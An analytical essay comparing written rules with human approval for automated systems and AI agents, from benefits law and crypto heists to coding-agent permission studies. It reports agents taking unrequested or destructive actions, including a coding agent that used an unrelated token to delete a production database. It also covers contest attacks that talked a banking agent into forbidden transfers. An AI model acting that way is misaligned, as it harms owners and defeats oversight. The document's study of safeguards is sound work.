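| What the tool did about "undue hardship" | Computer science teams | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so no student loan could qualify | 1 | 0 |
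| Asked users whether it applied to them | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Used a stricter and more definite test | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to an attorney | 0 | 1 |

Six teams left the question to the user, who probably knew least about how courts answer it. The law students recognised the problem, and most responded by making the test harsher. Several wanted a condition that a computer could easily check, so they replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled loans for people with incomes above it. People with a good case under the real law would have received discouraging advice.

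### Programs compared with officials

Supporters of encoded rules can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that officials also misread statutes, and do so differently in different offices. A program treats identical cases identically, anyone with access can inspect it, and one correction changes the outcome for everybody. Some governments hope to go further with "Rules as Code". COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, quotes a definition of this as drafting rules "in machine-consumable languages (code) so they can be read and used by computers". If drafters wrote the code and the statute together, they could find gaps in time to reword the law.

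Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue for keeping human discretion in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, but they accept the part of this reply that says automation can make decisions more consistent and reduce the effects of officials' bias. But consistency also means that one mistake reaches everyone in the same position. Robodebt's averaging could affect any casual worker in the country, many more people than a single official who misunderstood casual work could. A repeated mistake should at least be easier to find than thousands of unrelated ones, if someone looks for it.

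Only people with access to the code can inspect the rules in it. Citron found that people often got no meaningful notice of why a system had decided against them, and that hearing officers tended to assume the computer was right. Publishing the code would help with the first problem but might not help with the second, because a hearing officer who trusts the computer has little reason to read its code.

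The claim that code can be corrected at once is weakest for government systems. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said its ageing system and dependence on a vendor had affected how efficiently it could make necessary changes. Colorado has paid the consulting firm Deloitte $30 million to $50 million a year since 2018 to maintain and update its benefits system, according to the Colorado Center on Law and Policy's *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (2025). The organisation campaigns for changes to the system, but took the figures from contract documents.

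Correcting the code also does not help people it has already harmed. Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, but in May 2017 its staff were only about halfway through the 28,000 cases under review.

Correcting people's errors can also be slow. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) attributed some errors in the state's eligibility decisions to county workers and most of the rest to the computer system, which used out-of-date financial information or entered the wrong due date for a reply. The remedy for the workers' errors was training or clearer guidance. But the counties are autonomous, so nobody could guarantee that every worker would take the training or that local procedures would change immediately.

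That breakdown is about the closest these records come to a direct comparison, but it is a weak one. Workers and software handled the same applications together, so an error by one could have started with the other. Michigan's percentages cover only people the system had accused. The experiments show how translating rules into code goes wrong, but none gave the same cases to experienced officials. A fair test would give the same past cases to a program and to trained officials, and have reviewers judge the decisions without knowing who made them. It would also have to report whom the errors affected, because a program that makes fewer mistakes overall could still wrongly decide the cases of nearly everyone with uneven earnings.

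Agencies are meanwhile automating more. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, describes understaffed US states that are trying out AI in benefits administration. One state claims its system "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. With such a system, outsiders may have no written rule to compare with the statute.

Hartzog and colleagues propose that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should keep people involved at another. A camera could detect speeding, for example, while a person decides whether to send the ticket. After MiDAS, Michigan went further and let only trained staff decide whether a claimant had committed fraud. The agency's 2017 figures cover the reversal of old decisions and don't show whether those staff made fewer mistakes.

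## Human approval case by case: what happens when people decide

Michigan gave fraud decisions back to its staff, assuming that people would make fewer mistakes than the program had. Elsewhere, researchers, companies and thieves have tested that kind of assumption more directly. The researchers and companies recorded what phone users, programmers and hospital staff do when they have to approve or refuse something.

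### Three signatures at Bybit

The exchange Bybit kept a large store of ether in a multisig wallet that required at least three signatures. On 21 February 2025, its staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. Their signatures gave thieves more than $1.4 billion in assets, including 401,347 ether (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*).

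The signers used a web page run by Safe, which makes the multisig software. Safe said hackers had used a compromised machine to insert malicious code, as CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports. The page then displayed the expected transaction and sent a different one for signing. One signer said the web address was genuine and the display looked correct to everyone, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. He had not checked the data on his Ledger, the separate device that holds the key. Such devices often show contract data as long strings of characters, so checking might not have told him much.

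A multisig is supposed to protect against one careless signer. Suppose each signer overlooks a bad transaction one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three overlook it with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or once in a thousand. But all of Bybit's signers used the same compromised page, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out. A display that fools one signer will probably fool the others, so the real chance was far higher than one in a thousand. A fourth signer looking at the same page would have added very little. A signer who decoded the transaction on another computer, with other software, would have added a lot.

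The trick had also been used before. CertiK compares it to the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, in which attackers made the same company's software display legitimate transactions.

### Drift's stored approvals

Bybit lost the money as soon as its signers approved the wrong transaction, but at Drift, a trading platform on Solana, the theft came some time after the approvals.

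Drift lost about $280 million on 1 April 2026. The company blamed "a novel attack involving durable nonces" for the takeover of its Security Council's powers, in a statement quoted in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million from Solana* (Garcia, 2026). A signed Solana transaction normally expires within a minute or two, but a durable nonce keeps it valid until someone submits it, which is convenient when the signers aren't all available at the same time.

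According to Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*, the attacker misrepresented some transactions to legitimate signers, who approved them. Nobody had leaked a key, and the contracts had no bug. QuillAudits, a security firm, dates the attacker's preparations to 23–30 March. On 27 March, Drift moved its council to a new setup that required only two of five signatures and had no timelock. According to BlockSec's reconstruction from blockchain data and Drift's own timeline, the attacker submitted the stored approvals in two quick transactions on 1 April and gained full administrative control. The attacker then added a worthless token as collateral, inflated its price, relaxed the withdrawal limits and borrowed the valuable assets.

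Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) emphasizes the role of people, and the signers did approve the request in March. But an approval that stays valid for days works much like a rule written in advance, and nobody judged whether carrying out the request still made sense on 1 April. A timelock would have given the other three council members a chance to see that control was about to pass to a stranger.

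Both thefts relied on compromised approvals. The signatures were genuine, and the contracts checked them correctly. Stolen keys and deceived people account for about 44% of the losses in Beyer's collection of thefts, so these two are not anomalies. But they are a poor guide to everyday approvals, because skilled attackers spent weeks preparing them.

### What phone users did with permission requests

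Researchers used early smartphones to study how ordinary people make everyday decisions about permissions. The studies are dated because Android has since changed its permission system, but they measured things that later discussions of human approval often take for granted.

In 2011, Android phones showed a page listing an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others. They asked the 25 to find and install a shopping-coupon app on their own phones, then describe the permissions page they had just clicked through.

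| What the participant did | People (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Looked at the permissions | 4 |
| Didn't look, but knew the page listed them | 10 |
| Didn't know the page listed them | 10 |

Four of 24 is 17%, and with so few people the true share could be anywhere from 5% to 37%. But in the online survey, almost the same share, 17.5%, said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed something.

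Respondents did worse at understanding permissions than at paying attention to them. Only eight of 302 answered all three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one, but just over half of all answers included at least one right option. Many people had a rough idea of what a permission meant but thought it allowed either more or less than it did.

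Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions list volunteered that they used to read it and had stopped. About 90% of apps displayed such a warning, so it did little to help users tell a dangerous app from a harmless one. A few attentive people might still have protected others by writing reviews, since six of the 25 participants had learned about permissions from reviews and most read reviews before installing anything.

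An obvious improvement is to ask people at the moment an app requests the data, when they can see what it is doing. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) measured how often people would be asked. The researchers lent modified phones to 36 people for a week and recorded 27 million uses of permissions by apps. Most were trivial, such as checking for a network connection, so the researchers concentrated on twelve permissions that an earlier study had singled out for individual approval, mainly those covering location, text messages and browsing history.

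| Per user per day | Times |
|---|---|
| Apps used any permission | over 100,000 |
| Apps used one of the twelve sensitive permissions | 11,598 |
| Apps obtained sensitive data by doing so | 5,111 |

Even the last figure means a question every 17 seconds, day and night. A user who took three seconds to answer each one would spend more than four hours a day answering.

Asking once and remembering the answer, as iPhones did at the time, would avoid this. Wijesekera and colleagues rejected that solution because circumstances change. Someone may gladly let a map app read their location while they are looking at it but object when it does so at night. About three-quarters of the recorded permission uses happened when the user had no sign that the app was running. Drift's signers had a similar problem, because their approval stayed valid after the situation had changed.

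At the end of the week the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app used a sensitive permission, and asked whether they would have blocked it. They said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests, or 35%. The most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the data. For example, one participant did not know why an alarm clock needed their location.

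So people who ignore a list of permissions may have firm views once they see a particular use of one. But the 35% is probably too high as a forecast, because participants were answering questions in a laboratory, where no app was waiting to load and nothing would break if they said no.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

Coding agents have brought back the same design. Anthropic originally set up Claude Code, its coding agent, to wait for the user's approval before editing files or running commands on the user's computer. Anthropic has published more data on those approvals than anyone else, though it has a commercial interest in an agent that stops less often for approval.

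*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports an approval rate of 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

That may be true, but the rate can't establish it. Let d be the share of requests that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous requests that the user refuses, and f the share of harmless ones that the user refuses. The approval rate is then

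1 − dh − (1 − d)f.

Very different users can produce the same number. Here are three invented ones, each of whom receives 1,000 requests:

| User | Dangerous requests | Dangerous ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the dangerous ones | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% |
| Gets no dangerous requests but is fussy | 0 | 0 | 30 | 97% |

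A careful reviewer should approve nearly everything a well-behaved agent asks to do. The approval rate also leaves out people who have arranged not to receive requests. In Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

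Those users had replaced case-by-case judgement with a very loose policy set in advance. An organisation that requires approval for every action may therefore end up granting more excess permission than one that writes a moderately strict policy and asks for approval only for actions the policy doesn't cover.

### More freedom, more interruptions

Experience changes how people supervise. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over the same kind of span, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of its turns to about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

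Anthropic infers that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is reasonable, since someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Interruptions show that users are paying some attention, but not that they would notice a dangerous command.

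Watching also works only if there is time to act or a way to undo the damage. Anthropic used a Claude model to classify nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and 0.8% were classified as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The model could not always distinguish real actions from tests. If the figure is roughly right, watching is good enough for most actions, and approval beforehand matters for about one in 125.

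### A planted command

The approval rate does not determine h, so Anthropic measured h. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one approval request with the text of a clearly dangerous command that could not run.

The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

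| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised that to 89.6%, a very small gain for so many interruptions.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, and it fits what Felt and colleagues heard from people who had given up reading permissions. But Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous commands. If it didn't, people who click quickly may be overrepresented among those who had already dealt with 50 requests.

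The 13.6% probably understates how well programmers protect their own work. The testers had no project to lose, and they may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Still, real users would have to do several times better than the testers for manual approval to look like a strong safeguard, and the command was meant to be easy to spot.

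Data from real use show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions are not a random sample.

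The automated check also makes mistakes. In the March tests it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were included because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch such actions.

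Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. People are more likely to read a request that appears once a day than one that appears every minute, so asking less often makes better use of their attention, provided the requests come at the right moments.

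### When staff can override the rule

Programmers and phone users mostly received too many approval requests. In hospitals, the problem has instead been fixed rules that blocked access for people who needed it.

A typical rule lets a nurse open the records of patients on the nurse's own ward. If a patient collapses in a corridor, the first nurse to arrive may work on another ward and be refused access. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, describes care as often unpredictable and hard to map to strict rules, and puts access to information ahead of privacy in a crisis. Many hospitals therefore provide emergency access, often called "breaking the glass" after the cover on a fire alarm. The nurse overrides the refusal, enters a reason and sees the record immediately. Someone reviews the log later and can discipline staff who had no good reason.

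This splits the judgement between the person on the spot, who decides quickly and knows the situation best, and a reviewer, who decides more slowly and with more independence. It suits hospitals because a delay may kill a patient and staff can lose their jobs for snooping. It would not have suited Bybit, where the harm was immediate and the threat of dismissal could not deter an outside thief.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the logs of a hospital's electronic record system to see how staff used these exceptions. They found that the exceptions were too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptional. The log was too large, and the recorded reasons too vague, for anyone to audit it properly.

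The later review depends on exceptions being rare. In a hypothetical case where each exception takes five minutes to check, one reviewer can check 20 in under two hours, but if staff make 2,000 a day, the hospital needs about 21 full-time reviewers. Without them, nearly every employee can in effect open nearly every record, regardless of the written policy, and a snooper's entry is mixed in with thousands of legitimate ones.

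Adding reviewers would not entirely solve the problem. *Misuse of ‘Break-the-Glass’ Policies in Hospitals* explains that staff across departments often need patient data for reasons that aren't obvious to an outsider, which makes proper and improper access hard to tell apart. A reviewer who sees "patient care" as the reason for opening a record may have no practical way to check it.

The heavy use of exceptions suggests that the hospital's fixed rules did not fit the work. Staff may also have overridden the rules because it was quicker than requesting the correct access, and it is hard to tell which from a log. Either way, the exceptions are useful evidence for whoever writes the rules. If staff on one ward override the same refusal every morning for patients who arrive overnight, the rule should probably cover those patients. A person still has to decide, because a hospital's log, like Capital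 One's, can also record improper access.

### What an approver can and can't contribute

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure dangers avoided. But users can learn much more about the agent's purpose from a plan than from a single command, and can compare it with things they know but have never written down, such as that a customer is about to leave or a colleague is halfway through changing the same files.

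People can also object to something that nobody thought to forbid, as the participant with the alarm clock did. An administrator who had to approve the agent's request for "reports/salaries.xlsx" might well have paused at the file's name, even though the policy allowed it. But the administrator would have to see the real request, which Bybit's signers did not, and still be reading requests before approving them when it arrived.

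People are also slow. Even an emergency council takes about an hour to act, and an agent could run hundreds of commands in that time.

People also disagree about which requests to allow. Six of Wijesekera and colleagues' 36 participants would have allowed every request they were shown, while the other 30 would each have blocked at least one. Such differences are a matter of taste on a person's own phone, but in a company they would mean that the same request from an agent succeeds or fails depending on who reviews it. An attacker who can keep trying would only have to reach the most permissive approver once.

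## Studies of agent permissions written in advance

An owner can write down an agent's permissions before it starts work so that they do not depend on which reviewer is on duty. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this since 2024 and have begun testing them, mostly on coding agents and simulated payments.

### Who decides what an agent may do

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 research systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tries five commercial agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys a wider range of research, including work on how agents prove their identity and pass permissions to one another. The systems in these surveys decide permissions in three main ways.

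In the simplest, a user or developer fixes the rules, such as "the agent may read everything under reports/".

Other systems derive the rules from the task. If a user asks for a summary of the March sales figures, a language model might generate a rule that lets the agent read only the sales file and not the salary file. But if the user asks for a summary of every report, the rule could easily allow the salary file too.

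A model can also judge actions case by case in place of a person, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

Developers can combine these methods. For example, a language model can write a rule that an ordinary program then enforces.

Enforcement is deterministic if the same request under the same policy always gets the same answer. For example, a program that checks a payment's recipient against a list of approved recipients is deterministic. A language model might answer differently the next time, or an attacker might persuade it to change its answer. Michael and Roesner found deterministic enforcement in 12 of the 21 systems, but their count includes three that rely on the user's answers. Deterministic enforcement can still be wrong. If the list contains a fraudulent recipient, the program will approve that recipient every time.

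Of the 21 systems, 11 define their policies formally and 12 spare users most of the work of writing them, but no system does both and also enforces its policies deterministically.

Michael and Roesner tried the commercial agents in May and June 2026. The agents mostly either asked the user for approval or let a model decide, and users could not always tell which. With Claude's chatbot set to "Needs approval", the agent created an email draft without asking, and the browser's records marked the action as not needing approval.

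Deriving permissions from the task doesn't guarantee least privilege because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, the result depends on the agent's plan. An agent writing a report could process the approved records on the company's own computer or send a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. If it plans to use the outside service, a tool that grants only what the plan needs will still give it access to the larger dataset, which the task doesn't require.

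### What instruction files leave open

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, examined 84 such files from 64 popular projects to see which instructions a machine could enforce. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. The study's three main percentages are shares of different totals:

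| Finding | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an action ("policies") | 64% of 2,116 statements | 1,361 |
| Policies whose observance a computer could check from files or system activity | 83% of 1,361 policies | 1,127 |
| Checkable policies that need information missing from their text | 74% of 1,127 checkable policies | about 829 |

The 74% is therefore about 39% of all statements.

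One of the policies is "Run the full test suite before committing" (recording a set of code changes). A machine can't enforce this until somebody specifies which command runs the tests in that project. Another is "Do not update dependencies without approval", which depends on what the user has approved in the current session.

Zheng and colleagues describe the missing information as context that people cannot define statically, which is too strong for most of these policies. About 64% of the checkable policies depend on facts about the project, such as the test command. A developer who knows the project can write the command into the rule before any task begins and update it if the project changes. Only about 9% depend on the current task or on permission given during it. The study shows that one fixed set of rules won't work for every project, but not that three-quarters of the rules can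 be written only once the agent is at work.

The sample is mostly recent AI projects with public code. A bank's instructions to its agents might contain fewer coding conventions and more conditions about customers, which could be harder to decide in advance.

Zheng and colleagues' ActPlane system lets the agent read the project and write the missing details into rules, which the operating system then enforces. The agent can add restrictions for itself but can't weaken any that its owner loaded before it started. This limits the damage if the agent writes a bad rule.

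### Rules about sequences

Some instructions concern the order of actions, or what happens to data after the agent has read it. A rule that checks one action at a time can't enforce them. Such instructions make up 16% of the policies Zheng and colleagues found, and 81% of the projects had at least one.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends an email to someone outside the company. Its job may require both permissions, but together they let it send out confidential data. In an invented version, the company wants the agent to email customers, but not after it has read the payroll:

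| What the agent has already read | Next action | Rule about single actions | Rule about the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public price list | Email a customer | allows | allows |
| Payroll database | Email a customer | allows | refuses |

Kaptein and colleagues describe a policy as a function

v = f(a, p, x, s),

where a is the agent's identity, p the steps it has taken so far, x the action it proposes, s the state of the organisation and v the probability that the action breaks a rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores p. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how accurately anyone could estimate v.

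A rule about a sequence of actions needs a record of earlier steps, which some policy languages, such as Cedar, don't keep. ActPlane keeps this record with labels. A program that reads a secret file receives a label, which passes to whatever the program writes. A rule can then stop labelled data from leaving the computer. But a label shows only that secret data may have reached a file, and in a long session labels can spread so widely that the rules block harmless work.

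The forbidden sequence may also involve several agents. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The user's agent passes the job to two others and allows each to buy one item. Both agents stay within their limits, but the user can end up with two items. Preventing this requires a shared record in which an agent reserves the purchase before making it.

Human approval doesn't always solve the problem, because a reviewer who sees only the proposed email may not know what the agent read an hour earlier. Kaptein and colleagues therefore treat approval as one step a policy can require, and want the policy to specify when to ask for it and which earlier steps to show the reviewer.

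### A payment agent under attack

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports the most striking result in favour of strict rules, from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into transferring money. When the agent requested a transfer, a separate program checked the request against the agent's written permissions and could block it. Persuading the model to request a transfer did not affect this check.

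Attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% at the easiest level to 0% at the hardest:

| | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | any recipient, high spending limits | no permission to make payments |
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

The checking program was present at both levels, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of adding one. At the easiest level, it received 586 requests and allowed 581 because the policy permitted them. At the hardest level, it refused every payment, including any a real customer might have wanted, so zero was the only possible result if the program worked.

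The result also assumes that the software running the agent always calls the checking program, that the program evaluates the policy correctly, and that nobody has stolen the keys used to sign the permissions. The program checked each request separately, so it could have missed several small transfers that together exceeded an intended limit. Contestants chose which level to attempt. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system.

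Uchibeke's *APort Vault* (2026) describes the earlier zero as "structural rather than empirical" and contains a much better comparison. It replays 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the checking program. At the three middle levels, the policy permitted payments only to certain recipients. In 68,970 matched pairs, the models made 105 forbidden transfers without the program and none with it.

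The program therefore removed a failure rate of about 0.15%, far below the 74.6% in the earlier headline. But one success in about 650 attempts would matter to a bank if attackers could try thousands of times. The 0.15% is also uncertain, since one contestant's session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden transfers in the full set of runs without the program.

The agent could still make payments. Of the 69,297 runs with the program at these levels, 25,370 included a payment to a permitted recipient. But every request in the dataset came from someone attacking the agent, and the list of recipients restricted where the money could go without requiring a good reason to send it. Because the test included no ordinary customers, it provides no estimate of how often the program would refuse a legitimate payment.

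In many of the forbidden transfers, an attacker had convinced a model that someone had already verified the recipient. The checking program compared the recipient with the list without using the conversation, so the false claim made no difference.

### The cost of a stricter policy

Restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its job. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of a model and its surrounding software on 89 computing tasks. The agent's permissions ranged from full control of its test computer to a strictest policy under which it had no administrator rights, could reach only approved internet domains and could change files only in a few places.

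Every combination completed fewer tasks and cost more to run under the strictest policy. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16% to 167%. Success fell least with Grok 4.5, which also had the largest increase in cost. It fell most with Claude Sonnet 5, which cost only 21% more.

Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the policy. These account for about five points of the loss at both ends of the range. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%, and most of that loss came from a minority of tasks:

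| Tasks | Number | Success without restrictions | Success under strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own solution still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| The benchmark's own solution fails, but another one works | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% |

A company could use this pattern to test a proposed policy before putting an agent to work. If it has past tasks with known solutions, it can run those solutions under the policy and see which ones fail. The test won't show exactly how the agent will perform, but it will find many of the conflicts between the policy and the work.

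Some of the apparent failures came from errors in the benchmark. One task's automatic checker looked for a tool only at a location that the policy had made read-only, so it failed agents that had installed the tool elsewhere. Correcting the checker raised success on that task under the strictest policy from 0% to 81%.

Agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. In most of the additional failures, the agent ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building a substitute for something they could not obtain. The owner may want this, but it also means that an agent may treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around.

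The agents saw the restrictions only as ordinary error messages that gave no reason. Zheng and colleagues found that giving a reason can make an agent more likely to follow the rule afterward. They replayed 190 coding sessions based on 38 rules from the instruction files. When ActPlane detected a violation and refused the action without explanation, the agent then followed the rule in 27 of 86 cases. With an explanation, such as a reminder to run the tests first, it did so in 86 of 88.

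However, explaining refusals also increased wrongful interference with permitted work, from 1 to 18 of 76 sessions, presumably because agents obeyed even mistaken refusals when they came with a reason.

### Actions nobody asked for

Even a policy that fits the task can allow actions the user did not want. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old backup with the only copy of some important passwords. An agent that deletes the backup has gone beyond the request, but it could not have tidied the folder without permission to delete files.

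One study tested whether the wording of a request affected how often agents took unrequested actions. In 76 scenarios, an agent received the same task with and without a passage stating what the user had agreed to. Claude Code running a model called GLM-4.6 took no unrequested actions with the passage, but took them in 13 scenarios (17.1%) without it. Two other models each had a rate of 3.9% with the passage, compared with 15.8% and 21.1% without it.

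The 17.1% comes from a small, hand-picked set of scenarios. In a larger benchmark that also varied the files, the style of the request and other details, the same passage made a difference of only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. Even when such a passage works well, it only influences the agent and does not block any deletions.

The software around the model made a larger difference. In the 500 scenarios of the main benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unrequested actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average. But the researchers excluded OpenHands runs that timed out, which could have improved its figures. The two products also differ in other ways.

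The benchmark identifies unrequested actions by checking each run against a list written beforehand. When a person reviewed 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged runs were false alarms, all in one category of scenario. *SNARE* (2026), a later benchmark, also counts any unrequested change to the files, so its rates are not directly comparable. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead classifies actions by what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised. In Kaplow's terms, this replaces a rule with a standard, so it can cover actions that nobody listed.

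Access control can help if whoever writes the rules can name what needs protecting. A rule could let the agent delete only temporary files, which would save the backup but also stop the agent from removing junk with an unexpected name.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on controlling what coding agents can do and found that none of those on access control addressed unrequested actions. Rashidi suggests replaying the runs that Qu and colleagues recorded to see how many unrequested actions existing access-control systems would have stopped.

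### Mistaken policies

Every enforcement method that Rashidi reviewed assumes that a trustworthy author has written the policy correctly. The researchers test whether the system enforces that policy. They don't study what happens when the author grants too much by mistake, writes contradictory rules, or chooses a broad permission because a narrow one would take longer to write.

This leaves out failures in systems that execute their instructions correctly, which are a large part of the problem. Capital One's firewall role and the one-character error at Compound both led to such failures. Rashidi also notes that many published lists of commands that agents must not run have proved incomplete.

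Zheng and colleagues provide some evidence on such mistakes, although they set out to test enforcement. A language model turned their 38 written policies into code. ActPlane wrongly interfered with permitted work in 18 sessions, 17 of them because a rule was too broad. In 28 of the 114 sessions that broke a policy, the agent still hadn't followed it by the end, often because the rule was too narrow. The researchers then showed the model what had gone wrong in those 28 sessions and let it revise the rules once, which corrected 26.

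The improvement is encouraging, but the researchers already knew which sessions broke a policy, and an owner may not know that. The revision also addressed only missed violations, so it doesn't show whether the new rules interfered with more of the permitted work.

A correct policy can also lose its limits when one part of a system translates it for another, even if each part works as designed. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then gives the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential and finds it valid, but can't restrict the message to Alice because the credential doesn't include that limit.

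Owners also need a way to correct a policy when they discover a mistake. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's survey clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later, and two of those only between sessions. The commercial agents generally did better, but Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had no setting to withdraw access to a folder once the user had granted it in a session. None of the 21 surveyed systems had a formal proof that its enforcement code worked correctly.

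### Written rules and human approval on the same work

Few studies compare written rules with human approval on the same tasks. Anthropic's planted-command test compared people with an AI reviewer, not with a written rule. Qu and colleagues tested an agent that asks before continuing against others that don't, but did not measure how well people would answer its questions. According to a review cited by Rashidi, the forms of human oversight that companies use, including approval during a task, barely appear in academic research.

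Michael and Roesner mention one exception, Janus, a system Brigham and colleagues built to compare ways of involving users in permission decisions. Janus measures both security and ease of use, but it tests purpose-built versions of each approach, not commercial products.

The existing results are also hard to combine, because nearly all come from test tasks and each study measures something different. Uchibeke counted forbidden payments in a simulated bank, while Davidovich and colleagues counted completed computing tasks and did not test whether their restrictions prevented harm. A company considering that strict policy can learn that it might lower its agents' success rate by about seven percentage points on tasks they could still complete, but not how many damaging actions it would stop or whether a person reviewing the same agents would stop more.

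## Incident reports: agents acting within the permissions they held

In three incidents outside test environments between December 2025 and July 2026, an agent used a valid credential to delete something that people were relying on. The access system allowed each deletion, and nobody had attacked the agent.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live production database.

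The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It found a token, a kind of access key, in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted the database, but the token could also delete volumes. The agent used it to delete the production volume with one request, in nine seconds.

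Some later reports got the credential wrong. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, has the agent finding an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disagrees with Crane on two other points:

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Every token had full control | Narrower ones existed, but this one covered the whole account |
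| Backups | Deleted along with the volume | Only looked unavailable, and Railway also keeps copies elsewhere |

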